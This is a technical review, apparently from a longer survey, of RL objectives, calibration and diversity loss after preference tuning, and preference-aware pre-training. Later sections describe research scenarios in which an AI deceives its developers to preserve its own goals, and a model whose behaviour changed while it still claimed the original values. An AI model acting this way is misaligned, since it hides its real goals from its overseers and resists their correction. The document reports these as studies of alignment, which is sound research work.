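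When a small transformer was trained on a million different mazes, MaxRL did better with 4 samples per maze than RLOO (a form of ordinary reinforcement learning with a baseline) did with 128, and better with 16 than GRPO did with 128. On the GSM8K problems, a 360-million-parameter model was trained for up to 50 passes over the same data. RLOO and GRPO reached their best accuracy after about 10 passes, while MaxRL overtook them after about 30 and reached a higher peak.

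The largest tests trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 1,000 steps each on about 50,000 mathematics prompts, with 16 samples per prompt. On four benchmarks, including AIME 2025 and MATH-500, MaxRL's first-attempt accuracy matched or beat GRPO's. Its pass@k was also higher than both GRPO's and the untuned model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, sampling from the MaxRL models was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as from the GRPO models.

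These are strong results for a one-line code change, and the ImageNet test supports the explanation in terms of likelihood. However, the language models were small, and the efficiency figures assume a checker that never makes mistakes. The researchers suspect that GRPO's extra weight on easy prompts contributes to its poor results with many samples, but they leave a detailed test for later. MaxRL still depends on the base model's coverage.

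### Is the likelihood weighting the best one?

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) questions whether a closer match to maximum likelihood is always better. It studies a family of objectives that weight each prompt by p^(−γ), where p is the model's success rate on that prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning corresponds to γ = 0 and maximum likelihood to γ = 1, while higher values put even more weight on hard prompts. At γ = 1.5, a prompt with a 1% success rate has a weight of 1,000.

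To compare them fairly, Zheng gives every objective an update of the same length. Let w be a prompt's weight, v′ the value of a small increase in p under the developer's chosen test, and ℓ a measure of how easily training changes p. If prompts don't affect one another, the improvement from a small step is proportional to

Σ v′wℓ / √(Σ w²ℓ)

This is largest when w is proportional to v′. If the test is accuracy on the first attempt, equal increases in p count equally, so the best single step has γ = 0. If the test is the average log success rate, the best single step has γ = 1.

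Noise is another reason for caution, because at high values of γ a single lucky answer can dominate a training step. If only one of 32 samples is correct, Zheng's method multiplies the average gradient of the successes by 1/32 at γ = 0, by 1 at γ = 1 and by 16.5 at γ = 2, relative to a prompt with 32 correct samples.

His analysis covers one small step and includes no training runs. It doesn't explain why MaxRL reached higher first-attempt accuracy than ordinary reinforcement learning on mazes and GSM8K, where the one-step formula favours γ = 0. Perhaps early progress on hard prompts leads to higher accuracy later. Testing this would require training the same model with several values of γ and comparing the results at different points in training.

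## What preference tuning does to calibration and diversity

Log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data. Pre-training therefore pushes a model towards calibration and as much variety as people's writing contains, whereas maximizing expected reward doesn't push it towards either.

Suppose a model can't tell apart a set of questions with two options, A and B, and A is right for 70% of them. Under log loss, the best it can do is give A a probability of 0.7. Now suppose training pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model picks A with probability q, its expected reward is

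0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest at q = 1. A KL penalty only softens this. A earns 0.4 more than B on average, so tuning multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.4/β). That takes A's probability from 70% to 78% at β = 1 and to 99% at β = 0.1, although A is still right only 70% of the time. The model becomes overconfident even though the reward contains no mistakes.

### Calibration before and after tuning

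The best-known measurement comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, OpenAI recorded the probability the model gave each letter from A to D. They sorted these probabilities into bins and checked how often the letters in each bin were right. The expected calibration error, the average gap between probability and accuracy, was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the demonstrations.

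Tuning may distort a model's confidence without destroying the information in it. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that an RLHF model looked miscalibrated, but sampling at a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this. The two-option example suggests why changing the temperature alone can work. For moderate confidence, the gap in reward between the options is about half the base model's log-odds, so tuning multiplies the log-odds by roughly 1 + 1/(2β). Raising the temperature offsets this by dividing the log-odds by a constant.

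Outsiders can't repeat the GPT-4 test on most leading commercial models, because the developers keep the base versions private. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran a related test on open models, asking them to produce outcomes with stated probabilities, such as a fair coin toss. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B split its answers about 55 to 45, while the instruction-tuned version gave one side about 91% of the time.

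This test compares a model's probabilities with a target in the prompt, so it doesn't measure confidence in facts. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found a stronger link between certainty and accuracy after supervised and reasoning-oriented training. But that doesn't show whether calibration improved, because a model can rank its answers better by confidence and still be overconfident about all of them.

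### Less variety for the same prompt

Later research on diversity has followed the approach of Kirk and colleagues in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and to follow instructions, and compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-N sampling and RLHF. They measured how much answers varied for the same prompt and across different prompts. Their scores covered wording, meaning, and whether one answer contradicted or implied another.

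The RLHF models gave far less varied answers to the same prompt than the models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. But they performed better on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles for a model trained on Reddit posts. Kirk and colleagues concluded that the methods of the time involved a tradeoff between diversity and generalisation.

Jang and colleagues found a more extreme loss of variety in GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They told it to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B, so the instruction did affect its output. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

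Ordinary sampling settings can't correct this. On some targets, the favoured option scored 14 nats above the next one. Recovering a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the programming interface allows at most 2.

The researchers also compared base and tuned versions of three open models on five targets. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal.

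| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

More training doesn't always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on trillions more non-instruction tokens, had an error of 0.17. In OLMo 2, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Preference tuning can't be the only cause, because SFT accounts for about two-fifths of that increase and Mistral's developers publicly describe a process with no RLHF.

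The results for SFT look inconsistent with those of Skobelev and colleagues, who brought models close to human diversity by fine-tuning them on survey answers. The results probably differ because the survey data contained many people's answers to the same question, whereas instruction data often has one good answer per prompt. Preference data has a related gap, because an annotator who sees two answers can't tell how often the model would give each one.

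The base models weren't reliable samplers either. All three failed on both targets that had five unequal options. Even a perfect predictor of text could fail, because people favour certain numbers when they write down a "random" one.

### Describing instead of sampling

When Jang and colleagues asked for the whole distribution in one reply, GPT-4o's average error dropped from 0.52 to 0.03, but the prompt stated the distribution, so the model only had to repeat it.

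Their survey experiment is a better test. It compared GPT-4o's answers to 100 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of US opinion polls, with those of real respondents. In one method, the model played 100 people with different demographic profiles. It gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of the person-question pairs they checked, and its pooled answers had an error of 0.46. Asking the model directly for the distribution of public opinion cut the error to 0.22. For studies that need a separate answer from each simulated person, shuffling the options and rewording the question reduced the error by 21%.

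The distribution a model describes may still reflect the model more than the public. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for the probabilities that travellers would choose each of 300 US airports. Each model's top choices settled quickly over repeated requests, but different models disagreed. Llama models of different sizes had the same top five airports in fewer than 13% of cases, and changing the model's size shifted the distribution more than changing the prompt did. The study had no human data for comparison, so it can't show which model came closest to travellers' actual preferences.

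### Annotators who prefer typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the loss of variety to the preference data. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and annotators may do the same. If so, the reward contains a bonus for text that the base model finds probable:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

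π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r_true(y)/β) × exp((α/β) log π_ref(y))

The last factor is π_ref(y) to the power α/β, so

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Suppose a base model tells three jokes about coffee, which people consider equally good, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With α/β = 1, the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their total gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The chance that two requests produce the same joke rises from 46% to 65%.

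To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more probable answer got the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but some of that preference may not be bias. Raters may prefer the clearer of two equally correct answers, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, a per-token α of 0.57 corresponds to about 0.003 for the whole answer. The exponent would then be only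 1.06 at β = 0.05, but 3.9 at β = 0.001.

Typicality bias also can't explain narrowing in training stages where no annotator supplies the reward, such as the last stage of OLMo 2. It could be one of several causes, and it should matter most in creative writing, where many answers are equally good.

### Asking for five jokes at once

As a remedy, *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. Even if a tuned model always gives its most typical reply, the most typical reply to this request is a varied list. The paper tests the method on commercial and open models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table compares it with asking for one answer and with asking for five without probabilities. The automatic score measures how much the answers differ in meaning, from 0 to 100, and the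 human ratings of diversity range from 1 to 4.

| Task and measure | One answer | Five answers | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, human | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, automatic | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, human | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, automatic | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, human | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the benefit comes from asking for a list. The probabilities matter more for poems and stories, at least to human readers. The method also helped generate training data. After fine-tuning on 1,000 problems that GPT-4.1 wrote this way, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 32.7% on mathematics tests, compared with 26.1% when the problems were requested one at a time.

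Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, and the basic prompt somewhat reduced the quality of the smaller models' responses. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities had little advantage over asking for every answer at once without them. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o scored 92.8% for coverage when asked only for the answers and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities, while a small Llama model did slightly better when asked for both.

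### Does reverse KL cause the narrowing?

Researchers often attribute the loss of diversity after preference tuning to the direction of the KL divergence. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the usual view that reverse KL is mode-seeking, meaning a model fitted with it tends to settle on one cluster of likely answers.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, accept this for models too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A flexible enough model can match the target exactly, which makes both divergences zero. Maximising the penalised reward minimises reverse KL to π*, so it matters more whether π* itself is varied.

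At that optimum, the odds between two answers are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β). If A and B are equally probable under the reference model and A's reward is higher by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the optimum makes A more than 10⁴³ times as likely as B, so even a perfect optimiser would collapse onto one answer. If the rewards are equal, the two answers keep their original proportions at every value of β, so a rare correct approach stays rare relative to a common one.

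The same rule gives the point at which a good but unlikely answer becomes more probable than a worse, likelier one. In the chewing-gum example, the myth starts out twice as probable as the correct answer and scores 2 less. The two become equally probable at β = 2/log 2, or about 2.9, and the correct answer is more probable at any smaller β.

Changing the penalty to forward KL doesn't guarantee variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the gum example at β = 0.1, the correct answer has a probability of about 97% under this optimum, compared with almost 100% under reverse KL.

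A KL penalty does not rule out collapse, although some papers argue that it does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference model can produce. This guarantee offers little protection, since the probability could be as small as 10⁻⁴³. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that when solutions are grouped by similarity, almost all the probability goes to one group if the gap in reward is large enough relative to β.

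*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) still attributes the loss of diversity to the direction of KL when a program checks the answers. All correct answers then earn the same reward, so as the KL penalty's weight β approaches zero, the target approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed. This target can be quite varied, but the paper argues that training with reverse KL concentrates the model on only part of it.

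Their experiment is a direct test because it fixes the target and varies the divergence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. A setting α (which here does not mean the strength of typicality bias) moves the objective from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. Low values gave the best coverage (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) of any method tested, while high values gave the best success rate on a single attempt.

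The direction of KL therefore matters in real training, because training stops before it reaches the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues are right about the optimum, and their argument is decisive when rewards differ and β is tiny. In that case the target distribution itself lacks variety, and no choice of divergence can restore it.

### How training on expected reward picks a winner

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame expected reward itself. They study a model with a separate score for each possible answer and follow the exact gradient in very small steps. If p is an answer's probability and a its advantage (its reward minus the average reward), then

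rate of change of log(p_A/p_B) = p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B

The probabilities appear because the model samples likelier answers more often, so training reinforces them more often. If two answers are equally good, the likelier one therefore gains probability faster.

Suppose the gum myth has a probability of 0.6, a plain correct answer 0.3 and a fuller correct answer 0.1. Both correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the myth earns 0, so the average reward is 0.4 and each correct answer has an advantage of 0.6. At first, the plain answer's score rises at a rate of 0.18 and the fuller one's at 0.06. If we follow the formula until the myth's probability has fallen to 0.01, the plain answer goes from 3 times as likely as the fuller one to about 24 times as likely. The fuller answer's probability falls from 0.1 to about 0.04, even though it always earns the full reward.

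Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling this collapse inevitable whatever the exploration method, regularisation or optimiser. Expected reward doesn't depend on how a model divides its probability between equally good answers, so the narrowing here comes from the path of training, not the optimum. An update that changed each answer's score by its advantage alone would leave the ratio at 3 to 1. A KL penalty also changes the result, because the optimum under it preserves the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded answers. The drift towards one answer slows as the myth disappears, since the advantages shrink towards zero.

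Their analysis fills a gap in the argument about targets. Many developers use a very small β or none, so there is little to pull the ratio back during training. In that case, the formula predicts a loss of variety even when every correct answer earns the same reward.

### Which variety should an assistant keep?

Some narrowing is the purpose of preference tuning. An assistant should repeat the myth about swallowed gum far less often than web pages do.

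This improvement can lower diversity scores. If a developer removes the myth from the last example and keeps the proportions of the two correct answers, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The chance that two replies match rises from 46% to 63%, although the model can still give both correct answers. A drop in diversity is therefore harmful only if it removes answers that someone wanted. Removing the myth would be a problem for researchers who simulate public opinion, because they need it to appear at the rate at which people believe it.

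Several methods let the developer choose how to divide probability among good answers. The table shows their targets for the gum example, where both correct answers get a reward of 1.

| Training | Plain answer | Fuller answer | Myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Reward alone, until the myth reaches 1% | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Reward minus reverse KL, β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
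| Base model with wrong answers removed | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Equal probability for good answers, β = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Probability in proportion to reward | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Kruszewski and colleagues train the policy to match the base model's distribution with wrong answers removed. Their method gives extra reward to correct answers that the policy produces less often than this target distribution would. With α = 0.5, the extra reward is √4 − 1 = 1 for a correct answer at a quarter of its target probability, and zero for one at its target probability.

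GX-Chen and colleagues aim to give all good answers equal probability. Their method, MARA, picks the good answer z with the highest probability under the reference model, then adds β log [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)] to the reward of every other good answer y. This exactly cancels the differences in the reference model's probabilities for good answers. They report better quality and diversity from language models and from models that design molecules. However, because the target gives every good text the same probability, a solution that can be worded in many ways gets more total probability than one that can be worded in only a few.

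Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the share of sampled answers with the same outcome, which makes an outcome's probability proportional to its reward. In a two-dimensional grid with several equally good destinations, this cut the distance to the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The method needs a rule for deciding when two answers count as the same. If every essay in a batch counts as different, all the rewards grow by the same factor, and GRPO's rescaling of rewards cancels the change.

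More variety can also lead to better solutions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, add a loss that matches the policy's relative probabilities for a batch of answers to their rewards. On hard optimisation problems such as route planning, solution quality rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9%, and from 38.4% to 43.1% when the problems were presented as images. They attribute the improvement to approximating forward KL, but their loss is a squared difference. In their derivation, GRPO's target also contains only the highest-reward answer, so the improvement may come from replacing that target.

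Huang, Xu and Li preserve a variety of solution methods by having another model suggest a different approach for each group of attempts, and by adding a penalty that stops any one approach from dominating. This raised accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points for Qwen models and 11.5 for Phi models, on tests that included mathematics and programming. Ordinary training eventually broke down and lost accuracy in these experiments, so part of the gain comes from avoiding that failure.

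## Bringing preferences into pre-training

Apart from filtering the corpus, the methods described so far don't change pre-training. The base model first learns to repeat the chewing-gum myth 60% of the time, and later stages have to undo this. A developer could instead score the corpus before training and use the scores from the start of pre-training. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares plain maximum likelihood with five ways of doing this.

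### Five ways to use a score

Each method needs a scorer, a program that gives a score R to every segment x (a sentence or a line of code) in the corpus. In the table, t is a threshold, and π(x) is the probability of the segment given the text before it.

| Method | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | log π(x) |
| Filtering | log π(x), but only in documents with an average score above t |
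| Conditional training | log π(tag, x), with a "good" tag if R is at least t and a "bad" tag otherwise |
| Unlikelihood | log π(x) if R is above t; otherwise α × Σ log(1 − π(token)) |
| Reward-weighted regression | exp(R/β) × log π(x) |
| Advantage-weighted regression | exp((R − V)/β) × log π(x), where V is the score the model expected |

Filtering removes rejected documents, so the model learns nothing from them, while unlikelihood training keeps them and changes the loss. If a token in a bad segment has a probability of 0.6, its term is log(1 − 0.6), or −0.92, which rises towards zero as the token's probability falls. The gain from suppressing a token is therefore limited, unlike the gain from reversing the sign of the ordinary loss.

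Reward-weighted regression trains on the whole corpus but gives low-scoring text less weight. With β = 0.5, a sentence that scores −1 counts 14% as much as one that scores 0. The best fit is the corpus distribution reweighted by exp(R/β), where R is the score. This has the same form as the optimum for KL-penalised reward. The advantage-weighted version also trains the model to predict scores, then weights each segment by how far its score exceeds the prediction.

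### Conditional training, step by step

The developer scores each sentence, inserts a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it, and trains on the tagged text with the usual next-token loss. To generate text, the developer starts the model off with the "good" tag. The objective splits into two ordinary log-likelihoods:

log π(tag, x) = log π(tag) + log π(x given tag)

The preference determines the tag, and the model learns what kind of text follows each one. Suppose the gum question occurs 100 times in the corpus, and the scorer is as accurate as the filter in the rejection-sampling example, so it marks 27 correct answers and 6 myths as good. A model that fits the tagged corpus exactly gives these probabilities:

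| Condition | Myth | Correct answer | Quiz question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags in training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After the "good" tag | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| After the "bad" tag | 81% | 4% | 15% |

Filtering with the same scores would also give the correct answer 82% of the time, but it would discard 67 of the 100 passages, along with any facts and vocabulary in them. Conditional training uses all 100. The tag is harder to fake than the words "checked by doctors" in a prompt to an ordinary base model, because the scorer assigns it rather than the page's author.

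The tagged model can still produce bad text after the "bad" tag. A developer who keeps the weights private can block that tag, but anyone with the weights could probably restore the behaviour with a little training.

### Results on three tasks

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. The tasks were to avoid offensive text, to avoid personal details such as email addresses, and to write Python code that follows the PEP 8 style guide. A toxicity classifier, a detector of personal details and a style checker supplied the scores. The researchers then drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same programs. They measured general ability mainly by the forward KL from GPT-3 to the model.

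Conditional training reduced average toxicity from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and no other method beat it on both measures in any of the three tasks. Filtering came closest. It did best on code style, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on the personal details and code tasks. Unlikelihood worked well against toxicity but poorly on the other tasks. The two reward-weighted methods brought little improvement and made the models noticeably less like GPT-3.

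KL from GPT-3 favours models trained by plain likelihood, as GPT-3 was, so the researchers also ran ordinary benchmarks. Conditional training roughly matched plain likelihood on language tasks but did worse on programming problems. When models had 100 attempts at each programming problem, filtering was the only alternative that matched plain likelihood.

In another test, InstructGPT wrote prompts to provoke bad outputs and refined them over ten rounds. After the last round, conditional training still did up to ten times better than plain likelihood training at avoiding toxicity and personal details. But every method's scores kept getting worse from round to round, with no clear limit.

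These results show that training can make a base model produce text that a scorer rates well, with few drawbacks, but they show less about human preferences in general. One of the three scorers is a style checker, and none of them would penalize the gum myth, which is polite and contains no personal details. Using the same scorer for training and testing also hides its mistakes, because text that it wrongly rates well counts as a success both times.

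### Starting early or scoring more text

To test whether feedback has to come so early, Korbak and colleagues took models trained by plain likelihood on 50% or 90% of the data and switched them to the other objectives for the rest. Feedback throughout worked better. The average score for personal details (lower is better) was 0.0013 with conditional training from the start, 0.0018 when it covered the second half and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. After ten rounds of hostile prompts, the model with feedback throughout was about as bad as the fine-tuned model after one round.

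The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the models with early feedback also trained on more scored text. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. They also left out reinforcement learning with a KL penalty after failing to get competitive results from it, so the experiment doesn't compare conditional training with a working version of RLHF.

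Korbak notes in his thesis that the comparison between filtering and conditional training was also uneven, because filtering accepted or rejected whole documents while conditional training labelled smaller pieces. Some of conditional training's advantage may therefore come from its finer labels.

### Why removing bad text can backfire

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied similar ideas to models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite harmful passages in an educational style. They turned the worst passages into refusals of harmful requests, then turned those refusals into articles explaining why the requests were harmful.

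After pre-training, every model went through instruction tuning that included refusals, and then refused nearly all harmful requests. The differences appeared only after further fine-tuning on the GSM8K mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after this fine-tuning.

| Pre-training data | Successful requests |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
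| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never exposed to harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. Korbak and colleagues had found filtered models fairly robust, but tested those models without later tuning.

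Maini and colleagues then added a warning tag at random positions in harmful text. During generation, a search procedure keeps several candidate continuations and drops the half that the model rates most likely to be followed by the tag. This reduced the success rate to about 8%. Introducing the tag only in instruction tuning left the rate at about 30%, so the association between the tag and harmful text lasted much better when the model had learned it in pre-training.

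Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. With 10% from 4chan, the base model's toxicity on a standard test rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. But after DPO on general preference data, its toxicity was 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the model trained on clean text alone. Supervised fine-tuning produced a much smaller difference, 37.6 against 39.3. Toxicity after DPO rose again when the 4chan share reached 20%.

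Their explanation is that the model needs enough examples to form a distinct internal representation of toxicity, which later training can then suppress without disturbing much else. Supporting this, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations detected toxic text slightly better when the model had been trained on the 4chan data. The best mixture presumably depends on the model and the kind of harm, so 10% may not be the right proportion in other cases.

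Li and colleagues also tested a form of conditional training, in which each text was labeled with its toxicity. On the same test, those models scored 19.0 and 22.0, depending on the style of label, both better than DPO's scores with or without the 4chan data. On a second test they scored 30.1 and 28.3, close to the 31.2 of the clean model trained without labels, while the DPO model trained on 10% toxic data scored 13.0.

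### Text about how AI systems behave

A corpus also contains stories, news and research about AI systems, many of which describe systems that deceive people or refuse to be shut down. A model that completes text about "an AI assistant" may draw on those descriptions. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Some corpora included an extra 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations.

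Each scenario in the test offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers to preserve the model's own goals. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the scenarios in the article questions but not about those in the textbook questions. The figures measure how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Pre-training corpus | Article questions | Textbook questions |
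|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column is the better evidence, because thousands of synthetic documents covered situations like the one in each article question. The effect also persisted after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed in the system prompt to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on extra aligned text chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. After this tuning, the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one, similar to the result with toxic data.

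The positive documents lowered the average score on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. They did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful data starts behaving badly in other contexts too. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting over many steps, and Tice and colleagues did not test whether the effect persists after reinforcement learning.

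### Does it have to start at the first token?

Adding the positive documents only in the final 1% of base training worked almost as well. After fine-tuning and DPO, a model trained this way made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found that the best time to introduce them depends on how the model generates text. They introduced the data from *Safety Pretraining* after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens, with only safe text until then. Under ordinary sampling, base models given this data from 20% or 60% onward were the safest, and a model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked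 best. The search with the warning tag worked best in most tests when the tags were present from the start. Starting earlier also meant training on more safety data, but more data did not consistently make the models safer.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, controlled the amount of data more carefully. They had another model write short first-person comments according to a list of values, and inserted these into about 10% of documents. Each comment followed a marker for the assistant, which later also introduced the assistant's replies. As in conditional training, the model learned by ordinary likelihood what should follow the marker. One version was trained on the comments throughout and another only near the end, but the loss was computed on exactly the same tokens in both.

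At 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the early version followed the listed values more closely than the late version and made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Its advantage on those dilemmas was 19 percentage points, up from about 4 in a smaller model trained on less data. But late training was enough to make the model resist jailbreaks. The benefits also shrank when the later fine-tuning data did not match the character in the comments.

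This result seems to conflict with the experiments by Tice and colleagues, in which documents added late in training worked well. The tasks may explain the difference, since recent training on closely related scenarios could be enough for familiar questions but not for new dilemmas. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of text using the same models and tests.

### How easily later training can override it

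*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used larger models, with up to about 110 billion parameters, and added the documents after the main part of pre-training. The models chose crews for trading ships in an invented world. Some models trained on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about maximising profit. The fine-tuning examples then showed choices that were right under both the charter and the profit motive, so they didn't indicate which to follow.

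When the two motives later conflicted, the model trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit, that fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

The models only partly learned to follow rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. Training on the charter raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. The effect was smaller still when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them. In a separate test with a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning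 but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

The earlier positive results mostly come from models whose later training was harmless or taught similar preferences. A few examples that teach the opposite are a harsher test, and a realistic one, because 2% of a large fine-tuning set could easily reward the wrong motive. The charter experiments didn't test preferences introduced from the first token, so Minder and colleagues could still be right that early values last longer.

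### Rewards during pre-training

A developer can also replace the likelihood objective with a reward during pre-training. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) have the model reason before each prediction and reward it for predicting the next token correctly. They report that the method improved next-token accuracy, which kept rising with more computation. They also report that it gave later reinforcement learning a stronger starting point.

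This reward includes no preference about what the text should say. It also replaces the log loss with a reward only for correct guesses, so the best policy always makes the most likely guess, which is the myth in the case of the gum question.

*RLP* (2025) stays closer to likelihood by rewarding a chain of thought for how much it helps predict the text that follows. If a thought raises the probability of the actual continuation from 0.3 to 0.6, the reward is log 2, or 0.69 nats. A thought is also rewarded for helping to predict a myth that appears in the text. Using this reward in the last phase of pre-training raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 19%.

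*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) does bring preferences into pre-training, using reinforcement learning to train a new model to continue the openings of passages from the corpus. An earlier, post-trained model rewrites the original continuation where it is unsafe or poor, and judges continuations for quality, safety and factual accuracy. The new model can therefore learn to steer away from a bad opening, which filtering would remove. But it also inherits the judge's mistakes from the start, and can pass them on if it becomes the next judge.

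The model has to generate text as it trains, which takes extra compute. The 2025 survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* argues that the method of Dong and colleagues uses too many resources and requires a base model that can already reason. If the method does require such a model, it extends likelihood training and can't replace it.

### The price of deciding early

Scoring a corpus takes less compute than training on it. Running a network takes roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token, while training one takes about 6. A scorer as large as the model, as in the toxicity experiment, therefore adds about a third to the compute needed for training. A one-billion-parameter scorer adds about 0.5% for a 70-billion-parameter model. Korbak and colleagues make the same argument and add that later work got good results by tagging only a fraction of the data.

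Rewriting text takes more computation. Maini and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters to generate about 100 billion tokens. By the same estimate, this takes at least a quarter as much computation as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, although other developers can reuse the rewritten text.

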